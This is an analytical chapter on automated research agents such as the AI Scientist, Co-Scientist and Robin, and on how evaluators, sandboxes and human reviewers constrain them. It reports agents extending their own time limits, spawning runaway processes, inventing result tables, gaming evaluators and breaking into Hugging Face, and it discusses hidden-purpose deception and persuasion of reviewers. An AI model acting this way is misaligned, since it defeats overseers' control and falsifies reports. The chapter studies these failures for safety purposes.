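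The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) lets the model change more than Vesper or Evo-Bench does. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and the rewritten agent can then make the next change. Because the search can favour changes to the agent itself, a tendency to write for the test could persist in its code even if its model's weights never changed. In Yu and colleagues' test, the system's 20-point gain disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. That may be ordinary overfitting, in which a system learns the peculiarities of its test cases, and it is not evidence that the agent tampered with anything.

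A search can overfit even if no candidate exploits the evaluator. Suppose a search tries 20 harnesses that each truly pass 60% of tasks, and scores each one on 30 tasks. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear nearly 17 points better than it is. The effect would be smaller for versions of one harness, because they resemble each other. With 160 tasks, as in Evo-Bench's practice set, the same calculation gives about 7 points. A final test on fresh tasks removes this bias, as long as nobody resumes the search after seeing the result.

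The amount of detail the evaluator returns also affects how good the resulting programs are. Cheng and colleagues varied it on a scheduling problem, in which a program rents cheap but unreliable cloud computers and must still finish its jobs on time. The best program cut costs by 7.7% when the generator received only the overall cost, by 13.0% with details of the five worst cases, and by 10.2% with a full breakdown of every case. They attribute the drop from 13.0% to 10.2% to overfitting. On this problem, limiting feedback to the five worst cases gave the generator less information about the test than the full breakdown did, and produced a better program.

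## The AI Scientist and later research agents

Vesper and Evo-Bench give a coding agent one problem and one score to raise. A research agent starts from a broad topic, chooses the question, runs the experiments and writes up the results. An early example is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released with academic partners in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented it as the first framework to automate machine-learning research from idea to finished paper, at less than $15 per paper.

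### From an idea to a reviewed paper

A run starts from a template, a small set of files that trains a simple model and plots the results. One template trains a small language model on text such as the works of Shakespeare. The AI Scientist's own language model then proposes research ideas, each with a plan for testing it, and grades them for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops ideas that are too close to published work.

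The model plans up to five experiments and edits the code for each one through Aider, an open-source coding assistant. If an experiment crashes or exceeds its time limit, the system returns the error to Aider, which can try up to four fixes. After each experiment the model takes notes and revises its plan. It then writes the plotting code and fills in a conference paper template section by section. Another language model reviews the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

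| Stage | What the model does | Check before the action takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Searches the web and a database, and grades its own ideas | None from outside the model |
| Code | Rewrites the experiment file | None |
| Experiments | Has the rewritten file run on the operator's computer | None, though crashes and time-outs come back afterwards |
| Next experiment | Reads the results and decides what to run | None |
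| Figures | Rewrites the plotting script, which then runs | None |
| Paper | Writes the text and picks the references | Typesetting software checks only that the document compiles |
| Review | A language model scores the finished paper | This is the first evaluator, and all the code has already run |

FunSearch also runs code before anyone has approved it, but it does so to evaluate the code, and a fixed program computes the score from what the code does. The AI Scientist's reviewer reads only the text of the paper, which the model wrote. An early version of the prompt told the model always to include ablation studies, experiments that remove parts of a method to see what each one contributes. When the budget did not allow them, the model sometimes invented a whole table of results. Lu and colleagues fixed this by telling the model to report only what it had observed, but the reviewer still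 has no way to detect an invented table.

The measurements could also mislead. In the language-modelling template, a few ideas let the network see some of the text it was supposed to predict, which lowered its measured error without improving the network. This is an ordinary evaluator exploit that a score-only search could have found. Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the generated papers as hints to follow up and not to take their content at face value.

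### Runs that changed their own limits

The 2024 paper also describes several runs that went wrong and attributes them to "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run, the model wrote an experiment file that relaunched itself, and the number of processes grew until a person intervened. In another, it changed the code to save a copy of the network after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments overran their time limit, the model sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar libraries.

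A model can do any of this without wanting freedom from supervision. The AI Scientist presented a time-out as an error to fix, and a longer limit did fix it. The error message did not show whether the operator cared about the limit or had set it arbitrarily. A mistake in the AI Scientist took effect as soon as the file ran, whereas the token-list mistake in Poudel and colleagues' searches had little influence until the evaluator selected it.

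Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container, an isolated software environment, with limited storage and internet access only to Semantic Scholar. The storage limit would have prevented the terabyte of saved networks, and a container can also cap the number of processes. Neither limit reliably protects a time limit that the model can edit, so the timer has to run in a separate process that the model cannot reach, as it does in a well-built evaluator.

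*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), retells the episode but places it in a "controlled sandbox". Cong Lu and Jeff Clune worked on both the collection and the AI Scientist. The 2024 description was written much closer to the runs and is probably more accurate.

The same freedom also let the system fix a mistake in one template, where Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create the results folder. Every run that produced a paper included the repair. A FunSearch generator writes only one function, so every candidate would have failed until a person fixed the template. Locking the surrounding files therefore prevents such repairs, though a single test run would reveal a fault like a missing folder.

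### Version 2 and its workshop paper

The first AI Scientist needed a person to write a template for each new topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template, so the model also writes the starting code. Experiments form a tree. At each node, the model writes a plan and a script, and the script runs immediately in a Python interpreter for up to an hour. A failed script becomes a node to debug, with its error message as feedback, and a successful one becomes a node to improve. The settings allow up to 57 nodes over four stages, and language models choose which nodes to extend and which one starts the next stage.

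This resembles AlphaEvolve's loop of candidates and feedback, but it has no fixed evaluator, because the model writes both the experiment and the code that measures the outcome. The selecting model then judges performance figures, training curves and plots that the first model produced.

Version 2 also downloads datasets from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, so it would not work in a sandbox that allows access only to Semantic Scholar. The operator has to allow and monitor each outside source an agent needs, whereas a cap set evaluator needs none.

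Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. The workshop received 43 submissions, and reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Yamada and colleagues withdrew it as agreed. The paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar concepts in new ways did not work.

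People chose among the system's outputs but did not edit any of the papers. They picked three ideas from about forty, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, and they left its success rate for later work. People therefore controlled which papers could reach the scientific literature, but they did not screen the system's scripts before they ran.

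The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions. If each of the three papers had been as likely to succeed as an average submission, the chance that at most one would get in was

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² ≈ 0.22

so one acceptance in three is compatible with papers of average workshop quality, and also with papers that were considerably worse. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the winning paper's code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. The criticisms that they report from the workshop's reviewers concern the paper's reasoning and the narrowness of its experiments, and do not mention the overlap. Finding it took somebody who read the code.

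An outside test by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues found more serious problems, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. They gave version 2 a dataset to which they had deliberately added noise, and it reported accuracies of 95% and sometimes 100%, which the noise made impossible. For example, if someone flips a tenth of the labels at random in a two-way classification, even a perfect classifier will match only about 90% of them. Version 2 and a second system, Agent Laboratory, also seemed at times to invent a dataset, analyse it, and report that they had used the original. Shah's team wrote a program to flag such faults and proposed that journals and conferences audit the logs and code behind AI-generated papers.

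### The reviewer as an evaluator

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes both versions and reports that newer models and more experiments per paper produced higher scores. The researchers' own automated reviewer assigned those scores, so the trend is only as reliable as its judgement.

They tested the reviewer on papers from 2025, too recent to have been in its training data, and found that it agreed with the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. The measure was balanced accuracy,

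1 − (FPR + FNR) / 2

where FPR is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would accept, and FNR is the share of accepted papers that it would reject. The reviewer's rates were 0.52 and 0.17. The human rates, from a NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers, were 0.17 and 0.52. Both pairs give about 0.66, but the errors are opposite. People turned down many good papers, while the automated reviewer let through half of the bad ones.

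That difference matters when the reviewer has to filter a large output. If 5% of the papers in an automated stream deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would, at the rates above, accept 0.05 × 0.83 + 0.95 × 0.52, or about 54% of the stream, and only 8% of the accepted papers would deserve it. Reviewers with the human rates would accept about 19%, of which 13% would deserve it. Both would be poor filters, but the automated one would accept nearly three times as many papers. The rates come from papers that people wrote, and they could be higher or lower for AI-generated papers that are fluent but wrong.

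### Open-ended research in 2026

Judging research remains a problem even as models get stronger. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose findings the agents could not look up. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. Original authors of each paper graded the results.

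The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They had a virtual machine, open web access, an email account, rented GPUs, $3,000 for model use and six days, including a one-day extension. This was far more access and resources than the other systems covered so far had. Nothing scored an action before it took effect, although people monitored the runs and stepped in three times to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

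The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 110. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

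An AI reviewer, which was given only the finished paper, rejected every draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, often for the same reasons as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also consulted outside AI reviewing tools, and when the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. The agents could decide how much weight to give each review, whereas in a score-only system the designer decides which evaluator counts.

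Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress if developers trained models on its verdicts. They also point out that their own reviewer is unproven, because both papers it reviewed deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The safety record was mixed. The group read the logs and code and found no significant attempt to game the reviews. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. On five occasions a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught each one. In one run, however, the agent saved an access token in its project repository. If an agent publishes a repository containing such a token, any reader can use it like a password to get into the account. A reviewer that scores the finished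 paper has no reason to look for the token.

The agents also lost track of instructions. They acknowledged the exploration time rules early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit. These lapses did no harm, but during a long run an agent could also lose track of a written rule about which accounts or machines to leave alone, whereas a technical restriction does not depend on the agent's memory.

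The researchers disclose that two questions are a small sample, that the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and that several members of their team had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. They repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent also failed to make a novel contribution, though it used real data and spent its whole budget in just over two days. The researchers have not yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5, two newer Anthropic models.

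### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company means a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

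Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, describes the limits OpenAI acknowledges. People choose the research priorities and judge the results, and agents rarely do the high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time and called for mandatory safety rules.

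Later figures from OpenAI are similar. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported in November that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs models after training. Some engineering evidently remains hard for agents, which qualifies their success in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

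These numbers matter for safety because some human supervision exists only to deal with agents' failures. Suppose a project has three consecutive tasks, and an agent completes each one unaided with probability 0.46, independently of the others. It then finishes the project without help about 10% of the time (0.46³). At 0.9 per task, it does so 73% of the time, so the person who used to step in would be absent from most projects, even if nobody had decided to remove the human gate.

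### What the wider design has cost

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company from which AI Scientist-v2 downloads its data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

A generator that receives only scores cannot do anything comparable. Breaking into a company's computers takes a series of actions on machines outside the evaluation, and choosing each action requires the result of the last one. In FunSearch, a single function would have to escape the sandbox with no information about what lay outside it, and the generator would get no feedback on whether the escape had worked.

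Selection does not help a series of candidates attack an outsider together unless the attack raises the score. Feedback lets later functions build on earlier ones, but a function that made partial progress toward a break-in would survive only if it also built large cap sets.

Selecting candidates by score favors those that exploit the evaluator, whether the system is a score-only search or an agent that can act. A score-only search can find flaws in the scoring by trial and error, while an agent can look further for information. By METR's account, the agents tried to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's agents left the test to look for this information. In Poudel and colleagues' searches, the programs that skipped the limit exploited a flaw that their own code could reach.

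The protection also depends on the operator's sandbox. Without one, a candidate can start copies of itself or fill a disk, much as the AI Scientist's experiments did, and it can read any access token its process holds. These accidents are easier to prevent for a packing function than for a research agent, which usually needs a network, files and passwords.

Results also take more work to check outside the score-only design. A laptop can check a record cap set, but Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each required days of work from experts on the question.

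## AI co-scientist and Robin: human researchers as the gate

The AI Scientist ran its scripts before anyone had read them. Some other research systems, such as Google's AI co-scientist, Robin from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, and the Virtual Lab, stop earlier. They read the literature, propose a drug, a mechanism or a protein, and leave a scientist to decide whether to test it. The scientists are the gate, and how well they filter proposals depends on what they can check, how much time they have and how easily the proposals sway them.

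### A tournament in place of an evaluator

Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a group of agents that all run on Gemini 2.0 with different instructions. A scientist enters a research goal and can attach papers. A Generation agent then searches the web and writes hypotheses, and a Reflection agent reviews them for correctness, novelty and safety. An Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the best ones. A Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the system adds this summary to the other agents' prompts. The model's weights never change, so any improvement during a run comes from this feedback.

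No program can run a hypothesis about leukaemia and return a score. In place of an evaluator, a Ranking agent holds a tournament in which a language model compares two hypotheses at a time and picks the better one. For the leading hypotheses, it first simulates a scientific debate between the two sides. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200, and the results move the rating up or down, as in chess. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

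P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A hypothesis rated 1400 should therefore beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time.

The rating predicts which hypothesis a language model will prefer, not which is true, so one hypothesis would come first even if all of them were false. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are automatic and not based on independent ground truth. They also tested how well the Reflection agent separates correct answers from incorrect ones on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. It scored 0.651 with web search and 0.643 without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Search helped much more with judging novelty. The agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

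Human experts also compared Co-Scientist with three models from Google and OpenAI on 11 research goals, ranking the four outputs from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 that would be expected if all four systems were equally good. Gottweis and colleagues call the evaluation too small for reliable conclusions.

### What happened in the laboratory

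The main laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might work against cancers they were not developed for. Oncologists chose five of its top 30 candidates for this leukaemia to test on cancer cells in a dish. Three slowed the cells, and two did little or nothing.

In a second round, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts chose three, and only KIRA6 worked. Its effect, measured by IC₅₀, depended heavily on the cells tested. IC₅₀ is the concentration that cuts growth by half, so a lower value means a stronger effect.

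| Cells | IC₅₀ of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control cells. But the control cells were more sensitive than two of the four leukaemia lines, so raising the dose enough to treat those two would probably harm healthy cells first. The group suggests that the drug may suit the type of leukaemia with primitive, stem-like cells.

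Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. Five showed clear synergy in MOLM-13 cells and three did in KG-1a cells, meaning the combined effect was greater than the separate drugs would predict.

Four of the eight single drugs that experts picked across the two rounds worked in at least some leukaemia cells. The main results include no tests of the 25 candidates that the oncologists passed over, or of drugs picked at random from the list, so it is unclear whether the experts chose better than the tournament's ranking or chance would have.

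In a liver disease project, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small laboratory-grown liver tissues. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. In another project, researchers asked how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished work. In two days Co-Scientist ranked the same answer first, that these pieces of DNA attach to the tails of different viruses. This is impressive, but the case was unusually easy for the reviewers because they already knew which hypothesis was right.

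### Robin: who chose and who tested

FutureHouse's Robin covers more of the research cycle than the AI co-scientist because its agents also analyse the results. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Robin*) used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. They describe it as the first system to autonomously discover and validate a drug candidate within a cycle of laboratory experiments, but they also call it semi-autonomous, which reflects the division of labour between its agents and human researchers.

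| Step | What Robin's agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Nothing | Named the disease |
| Mechanism | Proposed ten and chose one: helping cells in the retina clear away debris | Accepted the choice |
| Test | Proposed measuring how much the cells take up | Replaced the suggested test material with fluorescent beads that were easier to get, and ran the test |
| First drugs | Proposed and ranked 30 | Tested the top five |
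| Analysis | Wrote and ran the analysis code | Uploaded the data, wrote the instructions and repeated the analysis themselves |
| Follow-up | Suggested measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, one of the five drugs | Ran the experiment |
| Second round | Proposed more drugs | Tested ten |

A language model ranked the mechanisms and drugs by comparing them in pairs, much as in Co-Scientist. The analysis agent, Finch, gives the model a second way to act, because the code it writes runs before anyone reviews it. The scope for action is fairly limited here, since the code only has to read experimental data and draw charts.

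The second round produced ripasudil, a glaucoma drug approved in Japan. Finch's analysis found that it increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while the researchers' own analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The analysis is difficult partly because the analyst has to decide which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues say that human scientists also make these choices differently. Finch's answers also vary between runs on identical data, so Robin can launch ten analyses and combine them. This reduces random variation but cannot correct a mistake that most of the runs share. Finch also relies heavily on instructions written by experts.

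According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team said the finding needed more validation and was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by a Go-playing AI. *Nature* published the work in May 2026. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, a FutureHouse update by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), reports validation in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. Nobody has yet shown that the drug helps patients with the disease.

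### The Virtual Lab's protein designs

In the Virtual Lab, language-model agents take the roles of a research group. One is the principal investigator and sets the agenda, others are specialists such as immunologists, and a critic looks for errors. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the project, describes how the agents designed nanobodies, small proteins that can attach to a virus.

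The agents put together a sequence of existing programs that started with four known nanobodies, used a protein language model to suggest mutations, predicted how each mutant would attach to the virus and estimated the strength of the fit. A weighted sum of these results ranked the designs and left 92 for laboratory testing. Because most of the ranking came from specialised software, the system is closer to AlphaEvolve than to Co-Scientist with its debates. In the laboratory, cells produced the proteins well. One mutant gained binding to two recent variants, JN.1 and KP.3, and another gained binding to JN.1.

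Here the reviewers could check the method without judging each protein. Few people can predict from a chain of more than a hundred amino acids whether it will bind to a virus, but an expert can judge whether the programs were suitable and the weights sensible.

### What a reviewer can check, and when

Before a test, a reviewer can check whether the experiment is dangerous, whether the cited papers support the argument and whether the test is relevant to the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's first successful choice, Y-27632, to a single paper that reported the effect in retinal cells. Such a check takes an hour or two and shows how much evidence supports a confident recommendation. Approved drugs also have safety records, which makes a cell experiment easier to review.

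Reviewers have a much harder time checking what a list leaves out. The oncologists who reviewed Co-Scientist's suggestions saw 30 candidates from a list of 2,300 drugs, so a promising drug that lost its early matches would not have reached them. The system reads mostly open-access papers and has little access to failed experiments, which researchers often leave unpublished. A reviewer who knows the field may notice an obvious gap but will probably miss an obscure one.

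A language model can also write a good rationale for a proposal whatever its actual reason for making it. A model with a hidden purpose could recommend a drug or protein for one reason and give another, and the reviewer would see only the stated one. None of the studies found anything like this, but reading the rationale would be a poor way to detect it. A toxicity test of the material works whatever the model intended.

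People learn the size of the effect only afterwards, and each test addresses only a narrow question. Li's distinction between passing a test and supporting a broader claim applies to Co-Scientist and Robin too. Binimetinib, one of Co-Scientist's successes, halved the growth of three leukaemia cell lines at a concentration as low as 2 nanomolar. An earlier clinical trial had found that the drug did little on its own for patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment, and Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in the disease. The cell experiment justifies testing that idea further, but not treating patients with the drug.

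After the first gate, a drug candidate must still pass animal studies, clinical trials and regulatory review, so a mistaken approval at the cell stage wastes some reagents and a few weeks. Software and mathematics have fewer later stages, so a reviewer's approval may be the last check before other people rely on the result.

### How much people can review

Human review of Co-Scientist's work took little time. The expert spent less than an hour writing the goal for the leukaemia project and about three hours on the final review, which would average six minutes for each of the 30 candidates. The reviewers did not need to keep up with everything the system could write, because laboratory work limited how many proposals anyone could act on.

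Mathematics has no such limit. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model that it has not released. Suppose that a mathematician needs 20 hours to check one. The total is

722 × 20 = 14,440 hours

or about eight years of work for one person at 1,800 hours a year. Twenty hours is an assumption, and a difficult proof could take far longer.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and that the claim is worth attention. If this takes two hours and half the manuscripts have complete formal proofs, the total falls to

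361 × 2 + 361 × 20 = 7,942 hours

or about four and a half years. A hundred mathematicians could finish in two weeks or so, but only if they had the right specialities and nothing else to do. OpenAI itself warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

Reviewers could instead check a random sample. Reading 36 of the 722 manuscripts in full would take 720 hours. If 72 of the manuscripts were wrong, the sample would have about a 97.5% chance (1 − 0.95⁷²) of including at least one. If only three were wrong, the chance would be about 14%. Sampling is therefore a good way to estimate the quality of a large collection, but it can't serve as a gate against a rare dangerous item.

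Software companies already face a version of this problem. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before it merges into the product. Among the 802 developers studied, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3 by April 2026.

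| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such changes grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32% / 11%). The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

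Merge rates stayed roughly flat, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. This is the best evidence that lighter human review may be acceptable. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the serious mistakes, or the human reviewers had never caught many. But somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so it may not be typical.

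The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 224 organisations with prominent AI projects and found that human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. AI-written changes received less review than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who submitted the changes. Some of the difference therefore reflects the habits of the people who use AI most.

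Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular open-source projects had no recorded review. They note that maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged changes that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. Contributors with little ownership of the code also got their changes approved faster than core members did, although an outsider's work would seem to need more checking.

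### Reviewers can be persuaded

Early writers on oracles worried that an AI could manipulate the people who read its answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how persuasive current models are. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, first appeared in June and reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

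In the main design, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid preparation time and could win up to £1,000.

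The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching helped the debaters a little, but AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited AI to messages about as long and as slow as a person's. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

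AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when its messages were short and slow. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

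Technical review differs from this setting. The participants were members of the public who had signed up for online studies, and most of the topics were political questions on which values matter as much as facts. The AI was told to persuade, whereas Co-Scientist and Robin are told to find good hypotheses. A scientist can also take a week, look up the sources and ask a colleague. Nobody in the study reviewed a scientific proposal, so the results don't show how often an expert would approve a bad one.

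Some of the results probably carry over. Participants who knew more about the topic were only slightly better protected. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among the less informed and 5.4 among the better informed. Most of the effect on attitudes faded within five to ten months, but a researcher can approve an experiment in a moment, and it may start the next day.

Co-Scientist's tournament also unintentionally selects for persuasion, because the top-ranked hypotheses are those whose arguments won debates judged by a language model. If language models and people find similar arguments convincing, the list that reaches the expert favours proposals that read well. The designers could reduce this effect by having the Ranking agent judge a short, fixed summary of each hypothesis, and by giving the expert the same summary with links to the evidence. This borrows from the low-bandwidth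 oracle, but the benefit would be limited, since the AI with short messages was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

### What experts catch that a score misses

The best argument for the human gate is that experts notice problems that nobody thought to put into a score. People caught the token-keeping programs in Poudel and colleagues' searches and the overlapping test data behind the AI Scientist's accepted paper, and found reason to doubt the size of ripasudil's effect, each time by looking at the tokens, the code or the raw data.

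Reviewers are less effective when they see only the finished text. Undark describes Carl, an AI system from the Autoscience Institute that writes machine-learning papers with varying amounts of human help. Conference reviewers who did not know an AI was involved accepted three of its four papers. The papers may have deserved acceptance, but the reviewers could not see the material that would expose an invented dataset.

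David Leslie, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argues more broadly in the same article that science is a shared human practice, with layers of institutions, methods and history, and that a predictive model captures only a small part of it. Experts can ask who would benefit from a treatment or whether a question deserves an answer. A tournament between hypotheses can't settle these questions. This is a good reason to have people choose the goals, but a weaker reason to rely on them to find errors, because a tired expert with 30 long reports may miss an error that a simple test would catch.

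For safety, reviewers' access to the underlying data and enough time to review it matter more than their formal approval. The biology projects had both the data and the time, partly because the laboratory work was slow and the researchers who approved a test also ran it. Someone who has to handle the cells will probably read a protocol more carefully than someone who only approves it, though nobody has measured the difference.

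When *Nature* published both systems in May 2026, the two teams said that a scientist would always be in the loop, according to Nature Asia. Gottweis and colleagues write that connecting Co-Scientist to laboratory automation could eventually create a closed, autonomous loop. By August, Samuel Schmidgall and a large team at Google had connected it to a semi-automated reactor. They report in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026) that Co-Scientist designed a safer chemical route to MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, and that the reactor produced a material with a similar structure.

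## Laboratories in which the evaluator is a physical experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the measurements guide the next choice. The idea is older than language models. *Genesis* (2024), a paper on automating biology, describes two earlier "robot scientists" that the same researchers built. Adam discovered the function of several yeast enzymes, and Eve selected compounds for early drug development.

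When the evaluator is a physical experiment, confining the generator means something different, because every evaluation is an act. An evaluator for a cap set only calculates, but to score a recipe for a crystal, a laboratory has to mix the ingredients and heat them. Unlike a sandbox, the resulting product cannot simply be deleted, so somebody has to store or dispose of it.

A generator with no tools could therefore still cause an accident, depending on which experiments the laboratory will carry out on request. If every experiment in this set, X, is safe to carry out, no choice from X can cause an accident, whether a person, an optimiser or a language model makes it. In the bound Nq, q is the chance that one draw does harm during testing, and a safe X makes q zero. A safe X does not make the product safe to sell or use, which later tests have to check.

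### Optimisers that choose settings within fixed ranges

PoLARIS, a platform from North Carolina State University and Brown University, makes lead-free nanocrystals that might one day be useful in light detectors. *Nature Communications* published the work in May 2026. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, scientists chose the starting chemicals and set brightness as the property to improve. The platform then varied the proportions, the temperature and the reaction time. Each reaction took place in a tiny moving droplet, instruments measured the optical properties of the product, and an algorithm used the measurements to choose the next recipe. PoLARIS carried out 120 experiments in 12 hours and made the crystals brighter.

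Many such laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives each untested recipe x a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A common rule is to choose

x_next = the x in X with the highest μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ sets how much the search favours unfamiliar recipes. Suppose one recipe has a predicted brightness of 60 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 55 with an uncertainty of 6. With κ = 1 the familiar recipe wins by 62 to 61. With κ = 2 the unfamiliar one wins by 67 to 64.

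The set X is part of the rule, so the optimiser cannot choose a temperature outside the permitted range or a chemical that isn't connected to the machine. It also has no information about the laboratory that it could use to get around its limits. A chemist can review the whole set once, before the search begins. With three settings, the ranges form a box with eight corners. If more heat, more reagent and more time always add to the danger, the chemist only needs to check the corner where all three are highest. But some reactions are most violent at an intermediate ratio, so the reviewer still has to know the chemistry.

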